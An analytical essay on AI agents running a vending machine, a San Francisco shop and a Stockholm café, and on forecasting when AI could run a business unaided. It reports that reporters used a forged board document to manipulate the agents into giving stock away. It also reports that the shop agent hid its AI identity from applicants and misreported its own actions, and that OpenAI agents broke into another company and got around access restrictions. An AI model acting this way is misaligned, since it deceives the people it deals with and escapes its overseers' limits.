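By late 2025, Anthropic's staff had grown bored of trying to trick Claudius, so the company let Wall Street Journal reporters test both the early and the later set-up. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that the reporters talked Claudius into giving away its entire stock and the machine went bankrupt.

The chief executive agent, Cash, didn't prevent this. A passage from the Journal's story that a reader posted on Hacker News describes an official-looking document, apparently written with AI, in which the company's board suspended Cash's powers and all profit-making activities. Claudius passed the document to Cash, and the two discussed it. Cash accepted it, after which everything was free again.

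The reporters were trying to make the machine fail, so their results don't predict losses from ordinary customers. But the trial does show that the later phase's improvements depended partly on who the customers were. Anthropic listed its staff's declining interest in discounts among the reasons the business did better. A shop open to the public can't count on its customers losing interest in discounts, and one person who finds a trick can share it with thousands.

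### A shop in San Francisco

Andon Market opened on 10 April 2026 on Union Street, an expensive shopping street. Its AI agent, Luna, started on Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), a Polish summary of New York Times reporting. Luna did far more than Claudius had. It posted job advertisements, interviewed candidates, wrote an employee handbook and designed a logo. It also found painters on Yelp, instructed them by phone, paid them and left a review. It didn't always tell job applicants that it was an AI. When one applicant remarked that Luna's camera was off, the agent explained that it had no face.

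Andon Labs did the tasks that require a legal person. It signed the three-year lease, obtained the permits and is the staff's legal employer, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which draws on Bloomberg's coverage. When Luna cancels a shift, people at Andon Labs handle the pay.

Accounts differ on how independent the rest was. Thirteen days after the opening, a post in Luna's name, *On Running a Real Business*, listed orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, deals to sell artists' work, and schedule changes that no human had approved. Luna had asked "the Board" for help when a checkout tool broke. In September, a reporter from the news site SFGate, quoted on Slashdot, wrote that people still had to rubber-stamp every decision. An agent's description of its own independence is poor evidence, but the early purchases support Luna's,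 because a human who checked every order would probably have rejected some of the candles.

SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) reports that Luna, an AI store manager, ordered 1,000 toilet-seat covers for the staff bathroom, then mistook them for merchandise and put them on sale. Luna also paid its two female employees $2 an hour less than its male employee, which it explained by his greater experience. It first scheduled too few people for the weekend rush, and other scheduling errors closed the shop for several days. An AI-written entry in an incident database, OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), adds that Luna made false statements about its own actions and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan.

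Buying something was difficult too. The goods had no price labels, so customers had to pick up a phone and ask. When the SFGate reporter wanted a can of Olipop soda, the clerk wasn't allowed to sell it to him, and Luna replied that the shop didn't stock lollipops.

### Where the shop's money went

The early accounts of the shop's finances contradict one another. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a reprint of the April New York Times article, reports that the shop had lost $13,000 since opening. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* reports that Luna had spent about that much, which is not the same as a loss because unsold stock still has some value. In ABC7 New York's *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence*, a co-founder said that Luna was making a profit.

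By September, screens in the shop showed $60,000 left of the original $100,000. How much of the missing $40,000 was Luna's fault? The rent is $7,500 a month and the clerks earn $22 to $24 an hour. Suppose that one clerk works eight hours every day at $23. Over five months the shop would owe

rent: 5 × $7,500 = $37,500,

wages: 153 days × 8 × $23 ≈ $28,200.

That is about $65,700, not counting stock. Either sales brought in at least $25,700 more than the goods cost, or some bills aren't being paid from the $100,000. The first seems unlikely given SFGate's report that revenue was far below what the shop spent on running the AI model. Andon Labs is probably paying some costs separately, in which case the shop has lost more than $40,000.

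Any manager who sold as little would have lost most of that money. Luna's most famous mistakes cost far less. Even if the shop normally took $500 a day, closing for three days would have cost it $1,500 in sales, a small sum next to the rent. The bigger problem was that few people wanted what the shop sold. Visitors on a sunny weekday afternoon found board games, paperbacks, soap dispensers, few snacks and no other customers.

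Luna also seems to have set its target too low. It calculated that the shop would break even at about $500 a day. Rent and one clerk cost about $430 a day, so $500 is enough only if that is what remains after paying for the goods. If the goods cost half their selling price, the shop needs sales of at least $860 a day.

Andon Labs didn't open a second shop with a human manager, so it is unknown whether a person would have done better. Profit may not have been the staff's priority. The store lead told Axios, "We're not pushing sales" (*We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026). Barmann writes in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (2026) that the shop has no clear purpose except as marketing for Andon Labs. The company does have a product to sell, Pion, a platform for handing a whole business over to agents, which it announced in September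 and opened to a waiting list.

Shortly after the shop opened, Luna said that it could turn a profit within three months, but the founders thought this unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. The shop did not turn a profit in that time. The founders also forecast that models could well become good enough to make the shop profitable during its three-year lease, which runs until about the spring of 2029.

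### A café in Stockholm

The café that Andon Labs opened in the spring shows that early results can be misleading. On 15 May, about two weeks after the café opened, PYMNTS published *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). But people who came to see a café run by AI had little reason to return, and six months later it had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many of those days, running the agent, Mona, cost at least as much as the café took in, Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*.

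They had even less after Mona cancelled all fresh food over the summer because some pastries were going unsold and being thrown away, according to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026). By November the display was empty, and the only food left was a chocolate ball in a plastic wrapper. A barista said office workers and families came in at lunchtime, asked for food and left.

A little arithmetic shows what was wrong with eliminating waste. Suppose a cinnamon bun costs the café $1 and sells for $4, and the chance of selling one more bun today is p. Ordering it brings an expected profit of

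4p − 1,

which is positive whenever p is above 25%. A well-run café should therefore order some buns that have only a 30% chance of selling, and throw most of *those* away. Waste of zero means that it has ordered too few. The sum also leaves out the coffee that a customer buys with the bun.

The café's losses come from low sales rather than from rent and wages. Fewer than ten purchases a day wouldn't cover a single barista's shift, even if the café paid no rent. Mona's decision probably made a bad position worse, though nobody has published daily sales from before and after it.

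Andon Labs had moved Mona to a newer OpenAI model to help the café through the winter, but the display was still empty when visitors came in November. A better model may not reconsider a decision an earlier model made months before, particularly if the notes it receives record the decision as a success.

### Milestones and interventions

All these businesses passed the first of the four milestones, completing a test task, and reached the second, doing real work. None has shown that it can reach the third, operating for months without intervention. Correcting an agent's decision counts as an intervention, but restocking a shelf at its request doesn't, because the agent can't do physical work and a human manager would also ask someone else to do it.

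| Trial | What the agent managed | Known interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 | A simulated year | None, by design |
| Project Vend, spring 2025 | About a month of real sales, with Andon Labs posing as the wholesaler | At least 2: staff challenged the discounts and the invented colleague |
| Project Vend, later phase | Months of real sales, mostly without losses | A check on every purchase, and at least 3 rescues |
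| Andon Market | Five months of real sales, at a loss | At least 3: weekend staffing, a broken checkout tool and a forgotten attendance policy |
| Stockholm café | About seven months of real sales, at a loss | At least 1: the staff's warning about eggs in the oven |

These counts are minimums because they include only what someone thought worth telling a reporter or writing up. California counts how often driverless taxis stop for remote assistance, but nobody publishes a similar rate for shops. Without one, readers can't distinguish an agent that needs help every hour from one that needs it every month. The café's low count may mean only that fewer people have described its daily work.

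The fourth milestone, general adoption, is even further away. Andon Labs helped set up every one of these businesses, and although a waiting list for Pion shows that people are curious, it doesn't show that they have let AI agents run their businesses.

### Are the failures fixable?

The operators have a reasonable case that the failures can be fixed. Losses mostly disappeared within months between the two phases of Project Vend, and the fixes were simple, such as showing Claudius what its stock had cost. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune (2026) that the machine in Anthropic's office had become "a bit boring" after six months and that he doubted humans could do much better. Anthropic suspects that many of the failures happened because it trains its models to be helpful, so they treat customers as a friend would and have trouble refusing them. None of the Project Vend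 agents had special training in running a shop. Anthropic has suggested rewarding a model for sound business decisions during training, and until someone tries that, it's too early to call the failures permanent.

The evidence for this case is weaker than it looks, though, because too much changed at once. Claudius got new models and tools, but Anthropic also made it follow procedures, and its customers tired of asking for discounts. Andon Labs also bought a laser engraver, which made it much easier to sell metal cubes at a profit. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the AI. Fortune's article describes the machine as running with no human input, which doesn't match Anthropic's account of the later phase. The office was also an easy place to trade, because the customers were colleagues and there was no shop assistant to pay.

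Similar failures recurred in other businesses with newer models. Claudius went back to discounts days after abolishing them, and Luna forgot an attendance policy it had written. Claudius ignored a customer offering $100 for a drink, and Mona had nothing to sell to people asking for lunch. Better tools helped with the mistakes they targeted, but the agents in each new business made mistakes that nobody had planned for.

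Human staff have made up for some of the agents' shortcomings. According to Slashdot, a clerk at Andon Market told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the shop himself while an AI kept a checklist. He still called the AI, Luna, a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off, so Anthropic's prediction of AI middle managers may not be far wrong. But the arrangement works partly because he doesn't always obey, and nobody has tried running a shop in which the staff do exactly what the agent tells them. When Luna asks him to check something in the back, he sometimes stays on the shop floor because nobody else is there to watch it. Luna also keeps mistaking an electrical cover built into the floor for a loose coaster in photos, and asking him to pick it up.

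## Applying the record to forecasts of AI-run businesses

A forecaster who wants to know when AI agents will run businesses can draw on nine records of earlier forecasts.

| Record | Forecast | Lead time | Direction and size of error | Graded by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range technology forecasts | Inventions and their dates | 10–33 years | 14–45% on time in three of four studies; too early on balance if missing events count | Later researchers and expert panels |
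| Cost trends | Cost of a product | 1–20 years | Little bias up to 11 years; typically off by a factor of 1.5 at ten years and 3 at twenty | Researchers, using past data |
| Self-driving cars | Dates of driverless service | 1–14 years | Executives too early, often by three years or more; one sceptic eight years too late | Mostly the forecasters |
| Surveys of AI researchers | When AI can do given tasks | 5–45 years | Three years too late for school essays and perhaps 19 for theorems; too early for laundry | Nobody formally |
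| Forecasting contests | Test scores, revenue | 1–13 years | Far too low in 2021–22; close on most tests in 2025, but revenue too low by a factor of 1.9 | The organisers |
| METR's trend | Length of software tasks | 1–2 years | Too slow; a 12-hour horizon came 13 months early | METR's later measurements |
| *AI 2027* | AI progress month by month | 3–16 months so far | Too fast; actual pace 65% of the predicted one, later 70–90% | Its authors |
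| Company leaders | Agents as workers and programmers | 6–15 months | Too early for companies in general; at least three of six right somewhere | Nobody formally |
| AI-run businesses | Profits and products without human help | 3 months to 5 years | Too early where the date has passed | Operators and reporters |

These errors can't be averaged into one correction, because they are in different units and the graders used different standards. The contests were graded most carefully. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, from a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity with 169 entrants. The company leaders gave no probabilities, and their own companies supplied many of the figures used to judge their forecasts.

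### Forecasts still open

Gartner, which advises companies on technology, has made several of the best-known forecasts about agents at work. Gartner (2025) predicted how many agent projects companies would cancel and how many decisions agents would make. IT-Online's *Top AI trends in infrastructure and operations in 2027* (2026) reports a newer forecast about the departments that run companies' computer systems.

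Other forecasts give probabilities or median dates. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks. Metaculus' *Will AI successfully act on the instruction, “Go make $1 million”* (2024) turns Suleyman's test into a question with a deadline. In *When will the first company with a market cap above the given...*, also on Metaculus, will_aldred (2024) asks when an AI will openly head a much larger business. Mantic's *Will there be a billion-dollar company with only one person by 2040?* reproduces a question from the prediction market Manifold.

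| Source | Wording | Deadline | Forecast | Can it be scored as written? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner | "Over 40% of agentic AI projects will be canceled by the end of 2027" | End of 2027 | No probability | No |
| Gartner | "at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions" made "autonomously through agentic AI" | "by 2028" | No probability | No |
| IT-Online | "50% of organisations will use AI agents with minimal human involvement in IT operations" | "By 2030" | No probability | Only roughly, with a survey |
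| Forecasting Research Institute | "80% success on software tasks requiring 8 hours or more of human expert effort" | None | Medians: superforecasters 2028, experts 2030, public 2037 | Yes, if METR can measure it |
| Metaculus | "Go make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months" | Before 1 January 2030 | 13% | Not from the title alone |
| will_aldred | A company worth over $1 billion is "openly run by an AI CEO" | None before 2100 | Median August 2050 | Mostly |
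| Mantic | "a billion-dollar company with only one person" | 2040 | 37% in April 2025 | Yes, if its value and staffing are public |

Gartner didn't specify which projects its cancellation forecast covers. Suppose companies had 100 agent projects in June 2025, when Gartner made the forecast, and cancel 50 of them by the end of 2027. If they also start 300 more and cancel 60 of those, the forecast is right for the original 100, with 50% cancelled, but wrong for all 400 together, with 27.5% cancelled. Gartner also estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agents really did, so a grader would have to decide whether cancelling a chatbot relabelled as an agent counts.

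The forecast about work decisions is worse, because nobody counts work decisions. An agent that approves a thousand refunds in an afternoon makes a thousand decisions, while a manager who chooses a new supplier makes one. By choosing what to count, Gartner could probably report a share that reaches 15% or one that falls short. The deadline is also unclear, since "by 2028" could mean the beginning or the end of that year.

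The forecast about IT operations is easier to check because Gartner gives a starting point of nearly 0% in 2026 and could repeat its survey, though Gartner would still have to define "minimal". Reaching 50% in four years means adding about 12.5 percentage points a year. The share of American firms using any AI recently grew at about half that rate, although Gartner's clients tend to be larger than the average firm.

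The panel's question about eight-hour tasks is the best of these to score, and AI may reach that milestone earlier than forecast. According to the institute, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes in May, less than the 4 hours in METR's later figures. Growing from the institute's figure to eight hours takes 1.4 doublings, which would happen by about February 2027 even at METR's slowest rate, well before the superforecasters' median. But an 80% horizon of eight hours usually goes with a 50% horizon of 32 to 48 hours, and METR didn't trust its old tasks to measure anything above 16. AI could therefore reach the milestone before anyone can confirm it. A related Metaculus question, *When will an 8 hour, 80% reliability time horizon be achieved*, is about a model of "Claude Opus 4 scale", a condition that outsiders would struggle to check.

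The Metaculus question about AI chief executives had only 18 forecasters, so a few new answers could move its median by years. The word "openly" helps a grader, who can look for an announcement, but it also means a company could fulfil the forecast by giving an AI the title while people made the decisions.

### One shop, five requirements

None of these forecasts covers the event that would matter most to a small shop owner. A simple version of that event, "An agent runs a small shop at a profit for a year without intervention," combines five requirements, and different records are useful for each.

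| Part | Requirement | Most useful records |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The agent can do every task at least some of the time | Forecasting contests, METR's trend |
| Reliability | It does them thousands of times without a rescue | Self-driving cars |
| Cost | Sales cover the goods, rent, wages and AI model | Cost trends, AI-run businesses |
| Legal responsibility | Someone signs the contracts and answers for damage | Self-driving cars |
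| Owner's willingness | An owner leaves the agent alone for a year | Company leaders, AI-run businesses |

Capability is the smallest problem in forecasting AI-run businesses, because agents already choose goods, set prices, hire clerks and write rotas. Some forecasters tend to expect AI progress later than it comes, but that matters little here.

A forecast that AI will run a shop without human workers also depends on how well robots can do the physical work. Chip.pl's *Sześć humanoidów trafiło do sklepu* (2026) describes a 24-hour trial in which the Chinese company AGIBOT put six robots to work in a shop. They completed 1,730 tasks, or about 12 per robot per hour, but 39.5% of those were greeting or serving customers. Four robots passed the company's own exam and two failed. The trial matters only to forecasts that rule out human clerks, and the event they predict will probably come much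 later than an AI-run shop with human clerks.

The cost of AI is only one obstacle to profit. Even with a free AI model, Andon Market would need sales of about $314,000 a year to break even if its goods cost half their selling price. Cost trends can help predict the price of running a model, but not whether people will want what the shop sells or how much AI an agent will use. IT-Online reports Gartner's forecast that, through 2027, companies that pay for IT operations agents by usage, without a cap, will exceed their expected costs by more than 50%, compared with those on predictable plans.

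Legal responsibility is a minor problem if a company is allowed to sign for the agent, as Andon Labs does. Suleyman allowed for this in his original proposal, which Mantic's *Will AI make a net income of at least $1 mln* quotes: "You would still need a human to approve various points, open a bank account". If the agent itself had to be the legal owner, the date would depend on legislators, however much AI improved.

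Liability could still make it hard to run the shop without human intervention. Gartner (2026) predicts that by 2030 insurers will do more than regulators to shape how companies control AI, through strict conditions for liability cover. If an insurer required a person to approve every large payment, the shop could not be insured and also run without intervention. Regulators delayed even the leading robotaxi company, but that record probably overstates the legal delay for a shop, which needs no special permit for its software.

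The last requirement is an owner willing to leave the agent alone, and the forecast needs only one. Andon Labs has already handed over a shop and a café. Gartner found in January 2025 that 19% of 3,412 people at a webinar worked for organisations that had invested significantly in agents, and another 42% for ones that had invested cautiously. But investing in an agent is much easier than leaving it alone. An owner who cares more about the shop than the experiment will see an empty food display and tell the agent to order sandwiches, and that instruction is enough to make the forecast fail.

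Commercial owners may give up sooner. According to Chip.pl, the Chinese chain Hongqi Chain stopped developing a robotic sales system in July 2026, about a year after starting. The company had achieved some results but saw no economic reason to invest more.

### Thirty decisions a day

Reliability is the hardest requirement. Suppose the agent makes 30 decisions a day and gets each one right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of a day without an error is

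0.99^30 ≈ 74%.

A 30-day month contains 900 decisions, and the chance of getting them all right is

0.99^900 ≈ 0.01%.

If an agent catches a share c of its own errors before they do harm, the error rate falls from 1% to 1% × (1 − c).

| Share of errors the agent catches | Day without an uncaught error | 30-day month | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 0.01% | Practically zero |
| 50% | 86% | 1.1% | Practically zero |
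| 90% | 97% | 41% | 0.002% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 91% | 33% |
| 99.9% | 99.97% | 99% | 90% |

If an agent catches nine out of ten errors, the chance of a month with no uncaught errors rises from very low to close to even, but a full year without one remains very unlikely. For an even chance of an error-free year, the agent can miss only one error in about 15,800 decisions, which means catching 99.4% of errors. The operators of the AI-run shops haven't published the share of errors their agents catch.

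This calculation is too strict in one important way. The forecast rules out interventions, and most errors don't cause one. Nobody had to rescue Andon Market from its candles. Suppose the agent catches 90% of its errors and a human steps in for one in twenty of the rest. The chance that a decision leads to an intervention is then

1% × 10% × 5% = 0.005%,

and the chance of a year without one rises from 0.002% to 58%. The agent would still let through about 11 errors over the year, and the shop would have to make a profit despite them.

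It is also difficult to show that an agent is this reliable. Kwa and colleagues had too few tasks to measure time horizons even at a 95% success rate. To show with 95% confidence that interventions happen less than once in 15,800 decisions, an operator would need about 47,000 decisions in a row without an intervention. A single shop would take more than four years to make that many decisions, while a chain of fifty could make them in a month.

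### Are the errors independent?

All these figures assume that each decision is equally risky and that one error doesn't affect the next. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) gives some support for this. It used 10,664 runs to compare three possible shapes for the decline in success as tasks get longer. The pattern expected from a constant risk per step fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Most of the others looked more like a sudden drop, with strong models almost perfect up to a certain length and then failing. An agent of that kind could run a shop smoothly for months and then fail without warning. The type of task mattered almost as much as the model, so results from these tests may not carry over to a shop.

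Toby Ord, who proposed the constant failure rate in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, has since changed his mind. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) quotes his newer view that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. Later analyses replaced his formula with

P(success) = e^(−(t/s)^κ),

where t is the length of the task, s is a scale that differs between agents, and κ determines how the risk changes. When κ is 1 the risk is constant, and when it is lower the risk falls with time. One estimate put κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and at about 0.37 for people.

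If the same formula held for a shop whose first day goes well 74% of the time, the chance of a clean month would be 0.2% with a κ of 0.9 and 10% with a κ of 0.6, compared with 0.01% with a κ of 1. The chance of a clean year would be only 0.003% even with a κ of 0.6.

Even that improvement may not be real. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* argues that time-horizon data can't show whether the risk of failure falls during each task or whether some tasks are easier than others. Suppose an agent never fails in half of all shops and has a 10% chance of failing each day in the other half. On the first day, 5% of all the shops fail. After a month nearly all the failures have happened, so the average daily risk among the shops still running is close to zero, even though the risk in any remaining shop from the second half is still 10% a day.

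Repeating the same task many times can distinguish between the two explanations. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) calls the relevant property outcome consistency, meaning that an agent always succeeds or always fails at a given task. A 99% success rate could come from an agent that has a 1% chance of failing at anything, or from one that always fails at the same 1% of decisions. Rechecking its work would help the first agent, but the second would probably make the same mistake again, as Luna does with the cover in the shop's floor. However, an owner can find out which decisions the second agent gets wrong and design the shop to avoid them.

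### From the parts to a probability

The five parts can be combined by multiplying their probabilities, as long as each one assumes that the earlier parts have already worked out. Here is an invented example for one particular shop:

| Part | Probability, given the parts above it |
|---|---|
| Capability | 95% |
| Reliability | 30% |
| Cost | 40% |
| Legal responsibility | 95% |
| Owner's willingness | 60% |

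0.95 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.95 × 0.60 ≈ 6.5%.

Raising the capability estimate to 100% would barely change the overall probability, while doubling the reliability estimate would double it. Forecasters who split an event this way often arrive at too low a probability because they forget that each estimate should assume the earlier conditions have been met. An agent reliable enough to run a shop for a year is also more likely to make a profit, so the 40% chance of profit should be higher than the chance for an average agent.

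The forecast also says "a small shop", so any shop in the world would count. If 20 owners tried and each had an independent 6.5% chance, at least one would succeed 74% of the time. The real figure would be lower because many of the agents would run on the same model and share its weaknesses. One success among hundreds of attempts would also be weak evidence of how the next shop would do. For this reason, another Manifold question, copied in Mantic's *Will an AI autonomously earn more than $10,000 not through financial trading*, excludes activities such as gambling, where someone could launch many agents and wait for one to get lucky.

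### As fast as feasible, or as fast as it happens

Some forecasts assume that nothing slows AI development down. Kokotajlo and Lifland's latest dates for the Automated Coder apply only if progress is as fast as is technically feasible. Before August 2026, their published material implied that their dates allowed for other delays, but some of the forecasters had not allowed for them. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted when a model will reach the eight-hour horizon, so a delay for any reason counts against its dates.

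OpenAI held back its work several times in 2026 when further progress was still technically possible. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, it paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). In September it again paused training of its most capable models, after an agent got around restrictions on internet access, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters.

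To turn a conditional forecast into one about what will happen, a forecaster has to add the chance of a slowdown. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening by the end of 2028 at full speed but 20% if there is a serious slowdown, and that a slowdown has a 30% chance. The overall probability is

0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 48%.

The median date has moved from before the end of 2028 to after it, though the forecaster hasn't changed her view of the technology. She can use the same method with more than two possibilities. The UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes several, ranging from a significant slowdown to a "take-off". She could give a probability for each scenario and a probability for the shop if that scenario happens.

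Conditional forecasts are also harder to score. A strict grader could say that the 2026 pauses broke the condition, so nobody can ever mark the Automated Coder dates wrong. It would be more useful to estimate how long the pauses delayed progress and move the dates by that amount. But two weeks without training at one company needn't delay the whole field by two weeks, since its researchers can do other work and its rivals can carry on.

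A shopkeeper can use only models that companies have released, so a model that is finished on schedule but withheld doesn't help her. Forecasts should therefore give an earlier date for what AI can do in a laboratory than for what it does in a shop, and the gap could widen if fear of dangerous models delays releases.

### Making the shop forecast scorable

The shop forecast leaves "small", "profit" and "intervention" undefined. An earlier Manifold question about Suleyman's test is a good model for fixing this. According to Mantic, it required net income rather than sales and set a limit of 12 months instead of "a few". The AI could employ people as long as it remained the final decision-maker. The question also required a credible published account by August 2026. However, the phrase "minimal human intervention" still left room for argument.

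Here is a stricter version for the shop:

> Will an AI agent run a shop at a profit for twelve consecutive months, ending by 31 December 2029, without a human intervention?

- **The shop** sells physical goods to the public and takes at least $100,000 during the year. Its owner publishes its name and start date before the year begins.
- **The agent** decides what to stock, what to charge, when to order and whom to employ. People may do physical work and sign documents on its instructions.
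- **An intervention** is any occasion when a person overrules or corrects a decision, makes one the agent failed to make, or has to approve one before it takes effect. Advice about a decision counts even if the agent asks and pays for it. So does a new instruction written in response to a mistake, but a routine change of model doesn't.
- **Profit** is what remains after paying for goods, rent, wages, the AI model and technical support, at market prices. Sales to the owner's staff don't count.
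- **The evidence** is a complete log of the agent's decisions and a set of accounts checked by an outside accountant. If the owner hasn't published both by 31 March 2030, the answer is no.

Requiring owners to register the shop in advance stops them from choosing a lucky year afterwards, but someone could still register hundreds of shops, so a grader should report how many owners tried. The trials so far are also easy to grade under these rules. Andon Market fails because of its losses and its known interventions. The later phase of Project Vend mostly avoided losses, but it fails because a person checked every purchase.

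Because of the year-long requirement, a shop would have to start by 1 January 2027, a few weeks from now, for the question to resolve as yes before the end of that year. A forecaster who gives 2027 more than a tiny probability should be able to name a shop that has already started or is about to.

One drawback is that a shop with a single intervention gets the same answer as one with a thousand. Asking how many interventions a registered shop will need in its first year would avoid this. Forecasters could give a probability for each possible number, and a grader could score their forecasts with the CRPS, measuring error in interventions instead of years.
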